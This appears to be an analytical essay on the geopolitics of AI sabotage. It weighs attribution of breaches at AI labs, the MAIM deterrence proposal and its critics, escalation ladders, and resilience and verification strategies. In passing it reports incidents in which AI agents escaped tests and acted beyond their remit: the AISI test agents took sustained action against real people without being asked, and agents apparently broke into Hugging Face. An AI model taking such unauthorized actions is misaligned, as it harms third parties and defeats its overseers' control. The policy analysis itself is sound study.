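For those four days, the public knew that a major AI company had suffered a breach but not who was responsible. This did little harm in a calm July, but during a confrontation over Taiwan, a government might have seen a large, coordinated intrusion with no ransom demand and concluded that a rival state was responsible.

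A government's suspicion depends on what it believed before the breach as well as on the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence is three times as likely if a rival state is responsible as if somebody else is. A government that would normally blame the rival for one such incident in ten should now put the probability at 25 per cent. In a crisis, when it would have blamed the rival for half of them, the same evidence raises the probability to 75 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-four chance that retaliation would hit the wrong party.

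A government that thinks it is in a race already has reason to suspect its rival of having a motive for sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that a state committed to racing has reason to slow down its competitors as well as speed up its own work. Edwards (2017) points out that countries also have an incentive to overstate their cyber capabilities to deter others, but an innocent state that has done so will struggle to convince a victim that it couldn't have carried out an attack.

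Technical evidence may not help much to identify the attacker in the first few days. Google found comments in Russian on the server of one automated attack system, which suggests that a Russian speaker wrote or ran it, but anyone can write comments in Russian. Criminals and groups linked to Chinese espionage use some of the same free tools, so recognising the tool doesn't identify the user.

The victim can usually wait four days, since that is short compared with the weeks or months that sabotage might delay a project, and a later response can still punish the attacker. But if leaders think the breach is the start of a larger attack, for example on their military networks, four days may seem too long. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can help rivals avoid worse fighting in quiet times but are much more likely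 to cause escalation in an acute crisis. By this reasoning, an accident like the one at Hugging Face would be most dangerous during a crisis, when governments would have the least time to investigate it.

Investigators who correctly identify an attack's operator still have to work out whether anyone intended it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) discusses an incident in which the institute's own test agents took sustained action against real people without being asked to. AISI is part of the British government. If those people had been foreign officials, their government could have correctly traced the incident to the British state without learning that the agents' actions were accidental.

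A state that had deliberately sabotaged a rival could also claim that its agents had escaped from a test, and after the incidents of 2026 the claim would be plausible. A laboratory whose agents really had escaped would have to show the victim its records to prove it. OpenAI could share its records with METR, another American organisation, fairly easily. But a Chinese laboratory would have to show Washington how its unreleased agents worked, and it might prefer to remain under suspicion.

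## Could the threat of sabotage keep rivals from racing to superintelligence?

A government that expected its rivals to wreck any attempt to build superintelligence might decide not to try. In their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned this idea into a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, had bought the newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI war" two months earlier.

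The debate that followed relies on deterrence theory, comparisons with nuclear weapons and a few exercises.

### How would MAIM work?

A state that alone had superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate all the others. If it lost control, the system might destroy everyone, including people in countries that had played no part in building it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage the project before either could happen, and that a state that foresaw this would have little reason to start.

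The proposal treats only some AI development as a threat, mainly an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. MAIM is one part of a wider strategy that also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive.

A state would start with the mildest methods, spying on its rival's project and then secretly spoiling training runs. Next it would launch open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centres or their power supply. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique that presents David Abecassis's own views and not those of the whole institute, gives two reasons for escalating gradually. The rival gets several chances to back down, and the attacker doesn't know in advance how much force it will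 need.

The threat can deter states only if each can see roughly what the other is building and both have some idea of what would provoke an attack. The attacker must also be able to reach its targets, and the fighting must stop short of a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to discuss their red lines, prepare ways to sabotage rival projects, and build data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. They advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. Under their proposal, inspections would eventually supplement spying.

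Besides giving this advice, the paper predicts that states will threaten or sabotage each other's most dangerous projects even if nobody recommends it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, criticise the paper for not clearly separating the prediction from the advice. A government could believe the prediction but reject the advice, for example by burying its data centres as deep as it could.

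There is little evidence for the forecast so far. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, saw no sign in either country of the fear that MAIM assumes. American officials thought they were ahead and would stay ahead, and most Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. That is a good reason to expect plans for sabotage, but governments make many plans they never carry out, especially against nuclear powers.

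Proponents have also described MAIM in ways that make it sound less than mutual. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that supports MAIM, presents it as a framework for maintaining "strategic advantage" and restricting rivals' ambitions. This may appeal to Americans, but a Chinese official might conclude that the United States wants China's projects to stay vulnerable while its own move ahead.

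### How does it differ from nuclear deterrence?

The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack on the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made this deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. The table shows their comparison alongside Hendrycks and Khoja's responses.

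| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | To destroy the attacker's country after it attacks | To stop a project before it succeeds |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack, which is unmistakable | A dangerous stage of AI development, which nobody has defined exactly |
| Warning | Sensors can detect missiles in flight | A project could be hidden, or hard to judge even in the open |
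| Need to identify an attacker | Essential, to retaliate against the right country | Not needed to stop a project |
| What must remain vulnerable | Both countries' cities | Both countries' AI projects |
| Chance that the response works | Very high | Uncertain, and it may only cause a delay |
| Risk of losing control | Low, because warheads don't launch themselves | Higher, because an AI system might act on its own |
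| Shared understanding | Both sides know how it works | Governments have not yet agreed on the rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are wrong to judge MAIM as if it relied on retaliation. A state that disables a dangerous project has achieved its aim whether or not anyone discovers who did it, which is a fair answer to the complaint about attribution. They also expect less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, since it has to prevent a dangerous bid for superintelligence only for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

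But a government that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait before acting. If it has missiles hidden in submarines, it can investigate a suspicious radar signal and still respond if its cities are hit. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may lose its chance to act, because a rival that finishes first might be able to block any attack. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first.

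Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That case shows that states do attack projects they fear, but it gives little reason to expect stability, since another war followed the 2025 strikes even though Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### Where is the red line?

AI systems improve a little at a time, so a leader might advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Critics call this salami slicing. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and that a finished model can gain abilities when they give it better tools. A model trained to write ordinary software may also be good at AI research. If so, its owner could move from permitted to forbidden work very quickly.

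Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems doing fully automated research would be a clear enough red line. They argue that a line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. Laws with vague words such as "reasonable" still affect how people behave. Governments could hold talks to clarify what they meant, and a mild act of sabotage would warn a rival that it had gone too far.

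They are right that a vague threat can deter, although rivals may have left the American grid alone simply because they had little to gain from attacking it in peacetime. Salami slicing is also less of a problem than it seems, because a follower that keeps count of the small steps won't be fooled by them. In the earlier example, the follower attacks when it puts the chance that the leader is close to AGI above 0.4. If its estimate starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.03 a month, it passes the threshold in the fourth month, even though nothing dramatic has happened. The follower may find it harder to persuade allies and its own public that this was the month to attack.

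Automated research is a less convincing choice for the line. Laboratories automate research gradually, and by the time people are no longer involved, little time may remain for sabotage. Abecassis thinks the final stage could be too fast for a rival to identify and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would be long enough for some kinds of sabotage. Nobody can settle this from experience, and a government that waits for full automation is relying on Hendrycks and Khoja being right.

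MIRI's critique suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments could detect these activities more easily and would have more time to respond, but states would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better transparency could support earlier lines, so the two sides disagree less on this point than it may seem.

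### Can threats make projects more visible?

Outsiders can find large data centres far more easily than they can tell what the models inside can do. MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, since a state could attack a rival that refused them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the state needs inspections to know when its threat applies, but gets them only if the threat already works. He thinks the state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unconnected with AI, but that would be a new kind of blackmail, which governments have good reason to resist.

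Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, describes how poor visibility into each other's AI progress could lead two frightened governments into war. Each thinks that the other suspects it of being close to superintelligence and will soon attack. Each therefore has a reason to attack first, which would be pre-emption in the strict sense, and each knows that the other has the same reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect deterrence to start with ordinary spying and develop into verification, because states will not accept intrusive inspections until they have a strong reason to. They argue that if a rival hardened its project and refused all transparency, this would amply confirm its hostile intentions to other states.

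Most of this only partly answers Arnold. A race would be dangerous even without MAIM, but governments that had prepared and rehearsed sabotage could act on a false alarm more quickly. The answer to Abecassis is better, because spies see enough to give a threat some force before inspections begin. But refusing inspection is poor evidence of hostility. In the earlier models, a state with a harmless project may refuse because inspectors would learn where to strike later. Laboratories also have to protect themselves from criminals, so if an American company reached RAND's highest security level, Beijing could not tell from that alone whether the company was preparing a bid for dominance or guarding against theft.

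### Can sabotage stop a project that spreads out?

A state that feared attack could train its models at many sites, move some sites underground, and rebuild what it lost. Wildeford and Delaney think this could leave MAIM's threats with little deterrent effect. Abecassis adds that operators could switch off machines before malware reached all of them. Different sites may also use different hardware, so one piece of malware would not work everywhere.

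Abecassis has some evidence from crisis exercises. In two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both carried on more slowly. He had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results also depend on what the organisers believed about sabotage.

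Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take a long time, and a developer that spent its money on protection would fall behind competitors.

This answer rebuts the claim that dispersal already makes sabotage useless, but it does not show that sabotage could hold a project back for years, which MAIM requires. The chip supply is the best target because replacements are slow to make, but an attacker that damaged the factories in Taiwan would hurt its own developers too. Cyberattacks on the projects would probably cause shorter delays, and each might achieve less than the last.

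### Who would give up what?

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy the leader's, so threatening to retaliate against its AI sector would not deter it from attacking. He compares this to chess players, who will happily lose a rook to capture a queen, citing a March 2025 RAND commentary that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Mazarr.

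This makes "mutual" a poor description, but it also makes the follower's threat more believable, because a state with little to lose might well carry out sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, to be tempted by preventive war if it could neither disrupt nor steal its rivals' best models.

The same RAND commentary raised a more serious difficulty. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage gives it no obvious reason to stop in advance.

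A worked example shows when it would. Suppose that success would be worth 100 to the leader and that the project costs 10. The rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time, an 80 per cent chance of acting if it notices, and a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project if it acts. Together these give a 32 per cent chance that sabotage stops the project. Racing is then worth

(1 − 0.32) × 100 − 10 = 58

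If giving up is worth nothing to the leader, the threat of sabotage alone would make racing a bad bet only if the chance of being stopped exceeded 90 per cent.

| What changes | Value of racing | Value of holding back | The leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | Race |
| The rival also imposes a penalty of 100 whenever it acts | −6 | 0 | Hold back |
| The two sides have a deal worth 60 to the leader | 58 | 60 | Hold back |
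| The leader spends 10 more on protection, which halves the attacks' chance of working | 64 | 0 | Harden and race |

These invented numbers are consistent with Abecassis's conclusion that a threat to disrupt the project is probably too weak. To deter a determined leader, a rival would have to threaten broader punishment, which is far more dangerous. But the example also shows that the threat can work more safely alongside an agreement that lets both states keep a good share of the benefits. A moderate chance of sabotage may then be enough to make them prefer the agreement.

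Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could help even if it does not completely stop a determined state. It could push that state towards less dangerous methods, slow it by making it spend money on protection, and give its rivals more warning. The first effect is plausible, because a state that faces sabotage only if it automates all its research has a reason to keep people involved. The second depends on how well protection works. In the last row of the table, the threat of sabotage prompts the leader to buy protection that makes racing more attractive than it was before.

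### Would the ladder lead to war?

The RAND commentary warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other almost paranoidly for signs of a breakthrough. An attack might also look worse to its victim than the attacker intended. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney's later review of the debate, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that China's longest-range missiles seem unable to carry out a strike that Americans would know was not nuclear. China could therefore hardly expect a calm response if it bombed an American data centre.

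Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a race to superintelligence could escalate, but argue that an agreed escalation ladder makes this less likely than a sudden attack would. They also reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they regard the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage against it as self-defense. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

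Governments may well come to see sabotage as self-defence, but existing law gives less support to that view. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, whereas a preventive one usually isn't. Most sabotage of AI projects would be preventive, even if the attacker sincerely called it self-defence. The victim would probably also disagree about who started the fighting.

The ladder has another weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, and also that early sabotage can be used to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it, but a warning does depend on attribution. If a training run fails, the developers might blame a faulty cable and miss the warning, or blame the wrong country and perhaps retaliate against it. A saboteur that wants to send a warning has to reveal itself, at least privately, and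 then it can no longer safely deny the attack.

The lowest rungs of the escalation ladder are less useful than they look, because a single act of sabotage can't easily delay a rival in secret and also serve as a warning.

### What are the odds?

Delaney's review for IAPS, published in December 2025, breaks MAIM's forecast into three claims. The first is that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, the second is that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the ones before it are true. Multiplying them gives

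0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or roughly one chance in four that MAIM's dynamics slow American AI substantially.

By the same figures, the chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States refuses to back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent. For every three cases in which the threat works as its proponents hope, there are two in which China attacks and the race goes on. Delaney's probabilities are personal judgements, but a higher estimate for the second claim makes both outcomes more likely.

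Even someone who thinks MAIM would work may oppose it. Delaney argues that whether to support it depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly hopeless without a long pause has much more reason to accept some risk of missile strikes to get one than someone who expects researchers to succeed anyway.

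### Why would a state hide under a system that needs openness?

MAIM works best when states are open about their AI projects, because a rival that can see a project is less likely to attack it by mistake. But as a state gets closer to the red line, openness would show its rival more to fear, so the state has more reason to hide its work. Openness is least risky for a state in the years when its project threatens nobody.

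Arnold expects states to respond with secrecy, stronger efforts to catch spies, and false information that makes their projects look less advanced. Each would be a rational way to avoid sabotage.

MAIM's proponents might answer that states would keep their projects open because closing one would itself provoke an attack. The attack condition shows when that is true. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that an open project is close to AGI. It knows where the site is, so an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working. With L at 100 and c at 20, the expected benefit of attacking is 17.5, which is less than c, so the follower holds back. The leader then shuts out the inspectors, and the follower raises its estimate to 60 per cent. It still knows where the site is, so the expected benefit rises to 30, and it attacks.

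If the leader had kept the site secret from the start, an attack would have had only a 25 per cent chance of working. Even with an estimate of 0.6, the expected benefit would have been 15, and the follower would not have attacked. The threat of sabotage can therefore stop an open state from becoming secretive, but it also gives a state that expects to succeed a good reason never to open up.

MAIM requires a project to stay vulnerable as well as visible. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest security level, because weaker security lets rivals look inside and makes cyberattacks effective enough that they don't need missiles. But security weak enough for responsible governments to get in could also admit criminals, and a rival could steal the model instead of disabling it. In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender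 of MAIM says theft is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it also reduces the leader's advantage. But theft does this by giving a second state a dangerous model, which doesn't lower the risk of losing control of one.

### Protect, threaten or reassure?

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues covers three ways a state can try to prevent attacks on its own AI: protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. A state can combine them, but they interfere with one another.

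A defender has to pay for protection before knowing whether an attack will come, and protection slows the work. The defender also has to cover many kinds of target, including chip factories, power lines and researchers, while an attacker can look for one that has been neglected. Even an attack that will probably fail can be worth trying if it costs almost nothing. With L at 100, an attack that costs 1 and has a one in 20 chance of working is worth trying once the follower's estimate of p exceeds 0.2. Mueller also counts striking the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them as protection, but that is itself a preventive attack.

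Threats of retaliation can be cheaper, particularly for a country that already has powerful armed forces, but they work badly against covert attacks. A precise red line makes a threat clearer, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. A country could make retaliation more credible by placing AI sites near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. MAIM's proponents instead recommend remote sites that a rival could hit without killing many people.

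Reassurance aims to make peace more attractive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought not attacking would be worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reasoning the same way if they faced decisive defeat in AI. Joint research or shared technology might help. He recommends benefits that continue only while both sides behave well, since either side could later withdraw a single grand gesture. But reputations change slowly, and a government that already suspects its rival will always find something that confirms its suspicion.

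| Measure | What it helps | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening AI sites | Protecting them | Reassuring a rival that wants to be able to stop the project |
| Sharing AI technology | Reassuring the rival | Protection, because the rival becomes more capable |
| Building forces for retaliation | Making threats credible | Reassuring the rival, which may fear those forces |
| Attacking the rival's cyber forces first | Protection | Reassurance, and avoiding a wider war |
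| Getting better at identifying attackers | Protection and credible threats | Very little |

Mueller's most useful advice concerns measures like the one in the last row, which help without undermining anything else. He also wants the United States to test its AI industry for weak points and to avoid overselling AGI's military power, since exaggeration frightens rivals. The government needs private companies' cooperation for both, because they own most of the sites, may resist expensive precautions, and attract investors by promising that AGI will change everything.

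### The case for resilience and restraint

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, would begin by preparing the United States to withstand a rival's success in building AGI, so that the country could avoid disaster however the technology turns out and keep its options open afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller were inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

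Under what Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each would try to learn as much as possible about the other's projects. The United States would keep investing so that it never fell far behind. It would also protect its power grid, networks and public services against AI-related dangers in general, including terrorists who used AI to design a disease.

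His argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. A system might transform software long before it transformed biology, and factories would need years to turn many of its discoveries into products. In that case, no state would have a single moment in which it could seize lasting dominance, so rivals would not need a threat to stop it. MAIM's proponents fear a much more sudden change. If they are right, a promise not to interfere would leave the follower dependent on its nuclear weapons and the leader's good behaviour.

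The two proposals give opposite advice about hardening, so a government can't fully adopt both. Resilience seems the better choice for now. A state can strengthen its power grid without trusting its rival or knowing how close that rival is to superintelligence. If it is wrong, it will have overspent on transformers and spare data centres, which is better than having bombed a harmless project. A promise of restraint is weaker, because a state can break it when the stakes rise, but it is easy to make and may calm an undecided rival.

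Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably object that two heavily protected and secretive projects would alarm each other. Mueller thinks most resilience measures pose little threat because they add nothing to a country's ability to attack. That is true of an ordinary factory, but a rival that fears the AI itself may feel less safe once it can no longer stop the project. Resilience would therefore work better alongside checks on what the protected sites were doing. Both camps want much the same thing here, as Mazarr wants good intelligence and transparency, and Hendrycks and Khoja want verification. Delaney also recommends research on verification whether or not one favours MAIM.

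### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents. Mueller had recommended that the two countries discuss how to reduce AI risks, partly because he thought it was a mistake to assume their hostility would last forever.

Such a channel could be most useful in the first days after a breach. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead of Hugging Face, the American government could have used a direct line to say what had happened and help shut the agents down. Under MAIM, a government could also use the line to say which project alarmed it before sabotaging anything.

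The channel could not make either government believe the other, because a saboteur would also use it to deny responsibility. Messages would be more credible if they included something the victim could check immediately, such as the addresses the agents were using or instructions that made them stop. A saboteur would be reluctant to hand those over while its operation was still running.
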